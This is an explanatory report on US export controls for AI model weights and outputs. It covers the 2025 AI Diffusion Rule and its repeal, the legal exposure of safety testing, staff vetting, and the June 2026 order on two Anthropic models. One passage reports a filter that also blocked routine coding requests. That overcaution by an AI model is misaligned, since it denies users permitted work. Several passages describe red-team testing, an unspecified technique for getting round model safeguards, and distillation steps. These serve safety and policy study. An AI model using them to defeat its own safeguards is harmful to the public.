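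Most safety researchers who fine-tune open models use a tiny fraction of these amounts, so the limit would hardly have affected them.

BIS also exempted closed models that had fallen behind open ones, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if they could download a better one. A closed model qualified if its training had used fewer operations than a developer would need, with the most efficient published methods, to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would have been exempt. Each stronger open release would have raised the threshold. BIS added that the threshold should not fall when researchers found more efficient methods, so that a company would not suddenly lose its exemption.

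A developer could classify its own model using published guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and the Department of Energy. It could also ask BIS for a ruling.

In its introduction to the rule, BIS described this as an exemption for "less powerful" models, but the regulation compares the number of operations used in training, not the models' abilities. BIS wrote that closed developers had secret training methods. A company with such methods might have built a model that was better than any open one while using less computing power. Its weights would have been exempt under the regulation's wording, even though they were the kind a thief would most want.

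### Technology or software

The E in ECCN 4E091 marks it as an entry for technology, whereas software entries have a D. This fits awkwardly with the rule's introduction, where BIS describes AI models as software programs. It also stretches the EAR's definition of technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, because weights are the part of a model that makes it work, not instructions for using it.

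The deemed-export rule covers technology but exempts compiled programs. Because BIS classed weights as technology, showing them to a foreign colleague became a deemed export, and BIS then had to decide which foreign employees to exempt.

### Sending weights abroad

BIS required a licence to send controlled weights to any country. It created an exception, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, for organisations headquartered in the United States or one of 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

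An organisation based in one of these places could receive weights there or at an office almost anywhere else. It could not receive them in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It also had to store the weights in a facility with strict security, although BIS gave everyone until January 2026 to meet these standards. They included the following:

- An approved assessor had to certify each year that the facility met the US government's standards for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems.
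- The rooms housing the servers could have no windows, and the site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an alarm system with a 15-minute response.
- The weights had to sit on devices that no other organisation used.
- The operator had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface that touched the weights. If someone could have copied the weights out within six months at the permitted rate, the interface had to be a narrow one, such as an interface for questioning or fine-tuning the model.

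The last condition would have been awkward for interpretability researchers. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which someone could copy out in six months at about 127 kilobytes a second. Researchers who record a model's internal activity while it answers questions can easily generate data faster than that. They would have needed a specially reviewed interface, or to analyze the data inside the secure facility and send out only the results.

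Anyone who could not use the exception had to apply for a licence. If the recipient was headquartered outside the favoured places, BIS would presume denial, meaning it would refuse the licence unless the applicant gave it good reason not to.

Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) reported a presumption of denial for every application. BIS caused some of this confusion by writing the same thing in one passage of its introduction, but writing in another that it would presume approval for the favoured places. The regulation itself presumes denial only for recipients based elsewhere, and only the regulation has legal force.

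### Models trained in other countries

American export law can apply to goods made abroad with American technology, under a foreign direct product rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote one for model weights. If a foreign developer trained a closed model with 10²⁶ or more operations, using advanced chips that were subject to the EAR, the weights were also subject to the EAR. BIS believed that nobody could train such a model without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers were using chips made with American technology.

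Suppose a French company had trained a large closed model in France on such chips and wanted to give the weights to a university in Brazil. Even if no American had taken part and the weights had never been in the United States, the company would have needed a licence from BIS, which would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. Compressing or fine-tuning the model first, even on chips that the EAR did not cover, would have made no difference.

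### Foreign employees in the United States

Summaries of the rule also differ on which foreign employees could see controlled weights without a licence. BIS wrote in its introduction to the rule that the deemed-export requirement did not apply to "persons employed by" organisations headquartered in the United States or another favoured place. The regulation, in section 742.6(a)(13), is narrower and exempts only "permanent regular employees" of such organisations. Under the EAR, that means someone whose job lasts at least a year, or a long-term contractor who works full time for the organisation under its direction.

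A foreign researcher's nationality did not affect whether a licence was needed. The Chinese postdoc in the imaginary American laboratory could have opened the file of weights without one if employed there on a contract of at least a year. Even a Canadian summer intern or visiting student would have needed a licence. The permanent staff of an Indian company's California office would also have needed one, because the company has its headquarters in India.

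This helped large companies, whose researchers are mostly permanent staff, more than it helped AI safety research, where many people start in short fellowships. The regulation also does not explain how BIS would have judged an application for an intern. It presumes denial for recipients "headquartered" outside the favoured places, a test that does not fit individuals.

As worded, the exemption did not require the employee to work for the company that released the weights. A permanent employee of the AI Security Institute who visited California would apparently have qualified, because the institute is headquartered in London.

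### What safety researchers could have shared

| What the American laboratory wants to do | Under the January 2025 text |
|---|---|
| Send weights to the London institute, which has a secure facility | No application needed |
| Send them to the institute without such a facility | Licence needed, with approval likely |
| Send them to a university in Delhi | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| Send them to its own secure office in Bangalore | No application needed |
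| Show them to a Chinese employee in California on a two-year contract | No licence needed |
| Show them to a visiting Indian student in California | Licence needed |
| Let researchers abroad question the model over the internet | No new restriction |

In the Indian cases, access depended largely on where the researcher's employer had its headquarters. An Indian researcher in the laboratory's Bangalore office could have studied the weights, while an equally qualified one at a university across the city would have needed a licence to receive them. The London institute would have faced the same licence requirement if it had wanted a partner in Singapore to repeat its work.

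The university in Delhi could still have tested the model remotely, because BIS imposed no new restrictions on access over the internet. BIS presented this as a way for people everywhere to benefit from the best models while the weights stayed in a few secure places. But the university's researchers could not have found out whether the model would still refuse dangerous requests after an attacker altered its weights.

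### Why BIS wanted a control

BIS was worried that advanced models could help people without specialist training make biological or chemical weapons, or carry out serious cyberattacks. Developers build in safeguards against this, but someone who has the weights can remove them more easily. Weights are also the hardest part of a model to reproduce. The general design is often public, but training a new set of weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months.

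A single leak could also do lasting damage because stolen weights, unlike a stolen machine tool, can be copied without limit, and nobody can get them back. BIS therefore wanted to examine the security of every foreign recipient, including those in friendly countries. It also hoped that a slower spread would give people time to understand each generation of models and develop safety measures before the weights reached other countries.

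The Bureau of Industry and Security set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because smaller models were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. It said that no open-weight model was then known to have passed that level. It judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks for the time being, partly because they allow small independent groups to study the safety of AI models.

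### Objections to the control

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry and American allies protested against the AI Diffusion Rule. Much of the protest was about chips, but the provisions on model weights also had weaknesses.

Computing power is a rough guide to what a model can do. One of BIS's examples of a dangerous system was a model trained on chemical or biological data, but such a specialised model can be trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A general-purpose model can also improve through better methods or by spending longer on each answer, and the entry did not count the computing power used to answer questions after training. BIS accepted that better measures might appear and said it would consider them.

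The count of operations does have one great practical advantage. Companies budget it before training starts, so their lawyers can tell early whether the rule will apply. If the control had depended on a test of dangerous abilities, a company might have needed the results before it could show the weights to foreign visitors helping to run the test. Computing power seems reasonable for choosing which models to examine more closely, but it seems a poor measure of whether they are dangerous.

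The list of favoured places also left out some allies. It included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, and Poland, a NATO member, was not among them. A Polish university working with partners in Germany and France would have been the only one of the group to need a licence to receive the weights. BIS answered that even friendly countries differ in how well they prevent sensitive technology from leaking, and that one leak is enough. That is a fair reason to insist on secure storage, but a weaker one for presuming denial when a Polish laboratory meets the same security standards as a French one.

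The control exempted published weights. To give a trusted university in Delhi its model's weights to study, a company needed a licence it would probably not get, yet it could legally post the same weights online for everyone, including the Chinese military. This might have pushed some developers towards open release.

A company that has spent heavily on a closed model is unlikely to publish its weights just to avoid paperwork. Universities and non-profit groups would have had a stronger incentive to do so, but few could afford to train a model of this size. Even so, the law was stricter on limited sharing than on unlimited sharing, and careful safety researchers often want to share only in a limited way.

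All these objections, and BIS's case for the control, are somewhat weaker because developers rarely share the weights of their best models. BIS described those weights as closely held. If it had enforced the rule, most outside testers would have kept using remote access. The rule would have most affected those seeking the weights themselves, such as a government institute requesting them from a developer.

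### The decision not to enforce

On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It also planned to repeal and replace the rule. The announcement was a press release and did not change the regulation's text.

Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked GAO, the congressional audit office, whether Commerce had in effect made a new rule. The Congressional Review Act requires federal agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it can take effect, and gives Congress a special procedure for rejecting it. Commerce argued that the press release was only a first step towards a repeal, and that the department was merely informing the public how officials would use their discretion.

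In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May 2026, GAO agreed with Commerce that there was no final repeal for Congress to review, because Commerce had not yet taken the steps needed to repeal the rule. But GAO found that Commerce's refusal to enforce the rule was final and was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress.

GAO explained the difference by comparing earlier cases. When the Education Department suspended penalties for a year for people who missed student loan payments, the payments were still due and interest still built up. The department had changed only when it would penalise people. Commerce, by contrast, had set aside the licensing requirements for everyone, with no end date. It had also told GAO that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it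 hard to argue that the decision was an internal matter.

GAO's ruling confirmed that the AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect", but it did not restart enforcement, which GAO has no power to order. A company that emailed controlled weights to Delhi without a licence in early 2026 would therefore have broken a regulation that officials had publicly promised not to enforce. A later administration could have withdrawn that promise, so a cautious lawyer might well have advised the company to wait.

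### The repeal and what it left unregulated

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, when its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The new rule is mainly about Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Morrison Foerster confirms that BIS removed ECCN 4E091, the control on closed model weights, but kept some of the 2025 provisions on chips. The control on weights had been in the regulations for 22 months without being enforced.

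The Commerce Control List now has no entry that covers model weights on the basis of the model's size. Unless another entry describes them, the unpublished weights of even the largest civilian model are classed as EAR99, the residual category. An American developer can normally send them to London or Delhi without a licence. It can normally send them to a Chinese university too, if the university is not on the Entity List and the developer has no reason to expect a prohibited use. The separate embargoes on countries such as Iran and North Korea still apply, and the ITAR still cover weights for listed weapons.

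The repeal also ended the US claim to jurisdiction over closed models that foreign developers train abroad on American chips. The French company can now give its weights to the Brazilian university without asking BIS. The repeal removed the security conditions too, so a developer that sends weights abroad decides how well the recipient must guard them, unless a contract or another law sets the requirement. The developer's wish to keep its weights from competitors may restrain it more than anything left in the EAR.

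BIS did not settle whether weights are technology or software. The question has little practical effect while weights are classified as EAR99, but it will matter again if BIS writes a new control. BIS can also restrict a model without adding an entry to the control list, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

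## When a model's answers contain controlled information, 2025 to 2026

Since the repeal, companies have usually been free to send the weights of even the largest civilian models abroad, but they may not be free to send everything those models write. If a model answers a question about missiles with a working design for a guidance system, that design may be controlled information even though the model is not. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the fullest case for this view, drawing on work by the Law Reform Institute, a legal policy group.

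### Whether a machine's answer can be "technology"

The EAR's definition of technology, reprinted in the Defense Technology Security Administration's *Technology Definitions*, does not mention who or what produced the information. Like the ITAR's definition of technical data, it is based on what the information is for. Just Security argued that a missile schematic is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document.

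The Law Reform Institute tested whether models produce controlled information. It worked with an expert who used to help the State Department decide which items the ITAR cover. They asked public models from four leading American developers plain questions, without using tricks to get around safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category of weapon. The institute has kept the categories secret to avoid giving anyone a guide.

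The test showed that such answers are possible but did not measure how common they are. Nobody built anything from the answers to check them. This matters legally because a wrong design probably isn't information required to make a weapon. The classification was an expert's opinion, not a State Department ruling.

The controls on civilian technology have another limit, which the article doesn't discuss. They apply to technology that is "required" for a listed item, according to the *General Technology Note*, a rule for reading the Commerce Control List that the University of Washington has reprinted. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "required" technology as the part "peculiarly responsible" for the performance that puts the item on the list.

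BIS gives the example of a product that is controlled only if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Three techniques get the product to 399 megahertz, and two more take it past 400. Only the last two are "required". A model could explain the first three to a foreigner without releasing anything controlled under that entry, even if nobody could build the product without them. Much of the engineering information a model can provide is probably not "required" either. Berkeley Lab notes that the ITAR also exclude general principles commonly taught in schools and universities.

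A developer might also have a constitutional defence. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, thought that the First Amendment may give a model's outputs some protection.

### Whether it matters that the facts are public

Models learn largely from public text, and both the EAR and the ITAR exempt public information. If an answer only repeats what is on an open website, the EAR do not apply to it. The ITAR still might, because fewer ways of making information public qualify for their exemption.

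Many answers do more than repeat published information. A model can combine details from fifty papers into a design that none of them contains. If a human engineer did this, the design would be new technology and would remain unpublished until the engineer released it. There seems to be little reason to treat a model's design differently. Someone would have to search the literature to find out whether the design was new.

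Just Security also argued that an answer is not "published" just because it came from a model that anyone can use, since the answer goes to one person. This seems less certain, because a library book also reaches one reader at a time, and if everyone who asks a free model the same question gets the same answer, the information looks fairly public. That objection doesn't apply to an unreleased model, whose answers only a few people can see.

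### Who the exporter is

Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control" what leaves the country. A user in China who asks an American model for a radar design is the recipient. For a closed model, Just Security concluded that the exporter is the company that built the model and gave the user access, because the company chooses the safeguards and decides whom to let in. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault, so the company could face a penalty even if the user tricked the model.

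BIS's old opinions on cloud computing are consistent with this. In 2011, BIS cleared a cloud company that only stored its customers' information, whereas an AI developer's own model generates the answer. The 2014 opinion, on running programs for foreign customers, left open the possibility that the seller could export technology.

None of these opinions was about AI, and neither BIS nor the State Department had issued guidance on model outputs when the article appeared. A developer cannot easily comply by checking each answer, because an expert may need hours to classify one and the result depends on the user's nationality and location, which users can lie about. Refusing every question that touches either control list would make the model useless for much of aerospace and chipmaking. The remaining choice is to release the model and accept the legal risk.

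Britain has a similar problem. Azman, a barrister, argued in *Owning the Code, Losing Control* that under British law an AI system may need a licence if the exporter knows or suspects that the system's outputs could support a programme to build weapons of mass destruction.

### Why safety tests are the exposed case

Safety testers, unlike most users, deliberately ask models for information that export law covers. They test whether models will help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and with cyberattacks. The biological tests are the best documented. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how testers question a model about specialist knowledge, set it multi-step tasks, and hold long conversations with it to see whether it would make an attacker more skilful. They also record how easily its safeguards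 fail. The prompts, the answers and the final report could each contain controlled information.

Testers often use an internal version of the model, which may be more capable and have fewer safeguards than the public one. Their results are confidential, so the exemption for published information generally doesn't apply. Few people are qualified to do the work, and many of them are foreign.

Suppose the Chinese postdoc in the imaginary laboratory asks its unreleased model about a dangerous pathogen. If the answer contains controlled information, the laboratory makes a deemed export as soon as the postdoc reads it. What the laboratory should have done beforehand depends on the tester and on which regulations cover the answer:

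| Tester | If the EAR cover the answer | If the ITAR cover it |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen or green card holder | No licence | No licence |
| British citizen on a visa | Often no licence | State Department authorisation |
| Chinese citizen on a visa | BIS licence, in most cases | Authorisation, which the department normally refuses |

The British tester gets easier treatment under the EAR because Britain belongs to the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Under the ITAR, the exemptions for Britain, Australia and Canada exclude controlled information about biological agents, so the AUKUS exemption would not cover this information.

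Nobody knows which export controls, if any, apply to an answer until the model has given it. Bloomfield and colleagues pointed out that a first authorisation can take a month or more, while developers want to finish testing within weeks. Both departments can approve repeated transfers to named people over several years, so one application could cover several rounds of testing. But such an approval covers only specified technology, and developers run the tests to find out what information the model can provide.

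The EAR also bar American testers, even on teams with no foreigners, from providing any service that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons anywhere in the world. Bloomfield and colleagues argued that good-faith testing should not fall under this ban because it aims to prevent misuse, but BIS had not confirmed this.

It is hard to tell how much testing the rules have prevented. In a letter to the White House that October, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, complained of regulatory roadblocks to safety testing. OpenAI wanted BIS and the State Department to give a general authorisation for safety work in these fields with vetted staff, or to confirm that companies did not need one. Lehane does not identify any test that OpenAI delayed or dropped, and OpenAI would benefit from lighter rules.

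Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a narrower exception, open to approved organisations that screened their staff, kept records for the government and accepted audits. It might cover only foreigners from low-risk countries, so it would probably not help the Chinese postdoc. They also saw some good in the existing law, because a developer that may be liable for its public model's answers to foreigners has a reason to find out what information the model can provide before releasing it.

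### Findings too dangerous to publish

A university team might find a way to make a model give real help with producing a toxin, and want to publish the general method but keep the model's answers secret. The EAR's exemption for fundamental research depends on an intention to publish, so the team could lose its exemption by responsibly withholding the answers.

The text supports this reading. The Bureau of Industry and Security's note ending the exemption for results kept "restricted or proprietary" applies regardless of motive, so a team that withholds results to protect the public loses the exemption just as a company protecting a trade secret does.

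The note applies only to the technology that the team withholds, so the published method stays exempt. Even the withheld part may not need a licence, because a prompt that gets past a safeguard will rarely be technology for producing a listed item, though the model's answer to it might be.

The team still intends to publish if it tells the developer about the fault and waits for a fix before publishing. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies for the exemption whether or not a journal accepts it. But if the team promises not to publish without the developer's consent, the research loses the exemption for as long as that consent is required.

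A team can also voluntarily ask the US government to review its paper. BIS counts the research as intended for publication when the researchers release it in line with the review and any resulting controls. This could help with a paper that needs a few details removed, but not with a finding that the team means to keep secret permanently.

The most dangerous results may also fall outside the exemption because it covers only the kind of research that people "ordinarily" publish. If testers in a field ordinarily keep certain answers secret, those answers may never have qualified.

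The rule gives researchers the same poor incentive as the 2025 control on weights did. Under the EAR, a team may need a licence to show a dangerous finding to one trusted foreign expert, but usually does not need one to post it publicly.

### Vetting, logs and tiers of access

In July 2026 Just Security published a plan for keeping foreign staff at AI companies while guarding the most sensitive work. It adapts the technology control plans that other industries use, and scales the checks on each person to the harm that their access could do:

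| Access | Checks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government lists of restricted parties |
| Questioning unreleased models, or running weapons-related or cyber tests | A review of foreign travel, contacts and business ties |
| Moving raw weights or switching off safeguards | A detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting, drawing on the government's standards for security clearances |

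The plan also relies on logs of prompts and answers, which discourage misuse and help the company find and report violations. Logs cannot stop a violation, because the employee has already read the answer. A log of weapons-related tests also puts the most dangerous answers in one place, so the company would have to restrict who can read it.

State employment law complicates the deeper checks. Most leading US developers are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies if an employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission, and let the person ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they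 should not show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject.

Lyons's concern is reasonable, since a spy who reads the report learns what the investigators know. But the right to a copy also lets an innocent applicant correct a mistake, such as being confused with someone of the same name. Just Security suggested that Congress override the procedural requirements for a few defined, sensitive AI jobs and leave the rest of the law alone. Alternatively, the government could do the checking, keep the intelligence to itself and give the company only a recommendation, though the applicant would then have even less chance to respond.

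Companies might get government help with vetting staff under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to develop voluntary partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" help with vetting, as well as joint security research and exercises in attacking AI systems, but the agencies don't have to offer the vetting help.

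The memorandum does not specify who would do the vetting or by what standard. It is also not addressed to the Commerce Department, which issues deemed-export licences. Even if an intelligence agency cleared the postdoc, the laboratory would still need any licence the EAR require. The clearance might speed up the licence application, because BIS already consults the Defense and Energy Departments.

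### Limits based on nationality

The State Department's policy is to deny ITAR licences for Chinese nationals, even if they have been vetted. Just Security therefore accepted that companies would probably have to exclude Chinese nationals from work designed to draw out weapons-related answers, such as some biological tests, but thought companies should otherwise give them access to the models. The postdoc could still study most safeguards, but perhaps not the most important ones.

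According to Just Security, The Information reported that the administration had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether. Companies objected, and the administration left the ban out of an executive order in June 2026.

The security argument for a broad limit starts from the fact that nobody can take knowledge back. Access to a capable model is more useful than a stolen document, because the model can correct a design and answer follow-up questions. Vetting works only if it uncovers a person's ties, which a competent intelligence service will try to hide. A foreign government can also threaten the family of a loyal employee. Nationality is a crude test, but a company can apply it quickly.

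Screening by nationality also misses Americans who sell secrets and shuts out people who pose no threat. Excluding them increases risk, because a team without the right experts may miss a dangerous ability, and the company may then release the model to everyone. China has also tried to recruit leading researchers with no ties to the country, and Just Security warned that broad American restrictions would help it.

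The narrow exclusion from weapons-related tests is hard to avoid under the current ITAR, but the Law Reform Institute's test weakens the case for a broader exclusion. If plain questions to public models can produce what is probably technical data, keeping a vetted employee away from an internal model protects only the information that public models can't produce. That may be very little just before the model's release, but it could be a great deal if the company never releases it.

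## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred every foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing the company's two newest models without a licence. The US government had never before used export controls to take a commercial AI model off the market. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

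### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards, and anyone could use it. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using AI to defend computer systems.

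A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the order allowed up to 30 days for review and expressly created no licensing requirement. Anthropic gave officials a preview of its model and later said they had explicitly approved Fable 5's release.

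On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to raise concerns that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source at Anthropic, that the government called the company at 1 p.m. the next day and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

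Lutnick had sent an "is-informed" letter, in which the department tells one company that it needs a licence for named transactions, without writing a general rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had sent Nvidia similar letters in 2025 about selling some of its products to China, but the letter to Anthropic was much broader. Anthropic had to apply for a licence "until further notice" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including deemed exports, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

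Some summaries made the order sound even broader. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) described it as covering "domestic transfer", but under the EAR an in-country transfer takes place within a foreign country. The website Tech Jacks Solutions wrote that the order applied to green card holders, whom the EAR do not treat as foreign persons. US citizens and permanent residents therefore never needed a licence, but they lost access too. The order took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

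### The administration's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick told Anthropic that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

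Another official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings, according to *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes another official, who called export controls "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

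David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) adds that Sacks denied any connection with an earlier dispute, in which the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

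Anthropic replied on the evening of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger, and that other public models could already do what had alarmed officials. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a comparable weakness, no leading developer could release anything new. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

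A source close to Anthropic also denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The source said officials gave a deadline in their first call but no details. The administration official quoted in the same article blamed the company's "recklessness" and said its response had destroyed trust. Outsiders cannot tell which side's account of the calls is right.

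Anthropic has published more evidence about the danger than the administration has. The company later tested eight other models, including some from OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot, and reported that all of them could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. That weakens the case for singling out Fable 5. But officials could reasonably have worried about what someone might find next, because Fable 5 was the restricted Mythos 5 with safeguards added.

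It is also unclear whose assessment persuaded Lutnick. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on a risk evaluation, not a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have reached that view only after the order, or Lutnick may have relied more on the National Security Agency.

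### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that relaxed the restrictions for Mythos 5 only, and on 30 June he withdrew them altogether.

| From | Who needed a licence for Fable 5 | Who needed a licence for Mythos 5 |
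|---|---|---|
| 12 June | All foreign persons | All foreign persons |
| 26 June | All foreign persons | All foreign persons except approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own |
| 30 June | Nobody, under this order | Nobody, under this order |

Reports differ on who regained Mythos 5 on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* mentions only companies in its headline, while the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* adds government agencies. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), describes the recipients as "entities identified in Annex A to this letter and their foreign national employees". Anthropic described the entities as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

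For an American company on that list, the exemption for foreign employees mattered most, since its American staff had never needed a licence. Oddly, from 26 June an Indian engineer working at Anthropic on a visa could work with Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards.

Anthropic does not seem to have restored either model by checking customers' nationalities. Tech Jacks Solutions reported that Fable 5 had returned around 18 June with nationality checks, then withdrew the claim because it could not substantiate it. HSF Kramer found that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to prepare to comply with the order. The change is evidence that Anthropic considered such checks, but not that it used them to decide who regained access to Fable 5.

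Lutnick announced the end of the restrictions on 30 June, saying that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He specifically included deemed exports. His wording kept none of the controls, though S&P Global later called the withdrawal a partial reversal.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new filter, which Anthropic said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often, including routine coding and debugging. Mythos 5 remained restricted. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to more Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, so foreign testers did not automatically get the model when the licence requirement ended.

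The company also promised the government earlier access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, quick warnings about serious safeguard failures, and computing power for joint research. It made these promises while the order was in force or on the day it ended, so it is hard to tell whether it would have made them without the pressure of the order.

### Whether the model was a controlled item

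Lutnick relied on two legal powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Under the EAR (15 CFR 744.22(b)), BIS can require a licence for any item subject to those regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that a military-intelligence user in certain countries will get it.

Both powers apply to exports of an item, and Lutnick identified the item as the two models themselves. Mayer Brown noted that Commerce had never done this before. Commerce's 2025 control had covered only weights. The firm also pointed out that the EAR's definition of technology requires it to be necessary to develop, produce or use some item, and that Lutnick had not identified any such item for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The definition lists "models" as one form that information can take, but that word has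 been there since at least 1996 and has nothing to do with AI.

This objection is probably the easiest for the government to overcome. A model on a server consists of weights and code, which are normally subject to the EAR while unpublished. Section 744.22(b) does not require them to be on the control list. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the order, accepts in a footnote that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology. If Anthropic had wanted to email the weights to London, Lutnick's letter would very likely have applied.

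It seems doubtful that the exemption for published software would have given Anthropic a defence, although Harvard Law Review suggests it might have, because so many people used Fable 5. Hundreds of millions of people could send the model questions, but none could download a copy and pass it on, which the exemption requires.

The essay is also wrong that BIS had already rescinded the 2025 control on model weights. Officials had only promised not to enforce it. Reviving the control would not have achieved what Lutnick wanted, because it did not cover remote access or Anthropic's permanent staff.

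Section 4817 raises a separate problem because it requires the government to identify emerging technologies through an interagency process with public comment before controlling them. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked whether Commerce had followed this process for Anthropic's models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). BIS had listed several branches of AI in its 2018 request for comments, but requesting comments on a field does not amount to identifying a technology within it.

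Kessler later confirmed there had been no interagency review and said none was required, because is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. That may be a good answer for section 744.22(b), but it doesn't explain how Commerce could skip the first step of section 4817. The government's best argument is probably that Congress allowed interim controls because some dangers cannot wait for a long consultation. A court might accept this for a few weeks while the agencies consulted, but if Commerce never had to consult them, the process Congress wrote would have little effect. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the power before, so it had no earlier case to rely on.

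### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The more serious problem is that most people who used Fable 5 never received the model. They only sent questions to Anthropic's servers, and under BIS's opinions on cloud computing, this kind of remote use is not an export.

Lutnick's order treated Anthropic as exporting a model when it gave access to a user abroad, and as making a deemed export when the user was a foreigner in the United States. Harvard Law Review focuses on the second claim. A deemed export has to reveal technology or source code, and someone chatting with Fable 5 sees none of its weights, source code or design.

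Commerce could reply that users can learn a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, in a process called distillation. It works like this:

1. A rival developer sends the model a very large number of questions and saves the answers.
2. It trains its own model to give similar answers.
3. The new model acquires some of the original's abilities, although nobody has copied the original's weights.

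Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers do this to its models. If they can extract much of what makes a model valuable, it seems artificial to say they have received nothing.

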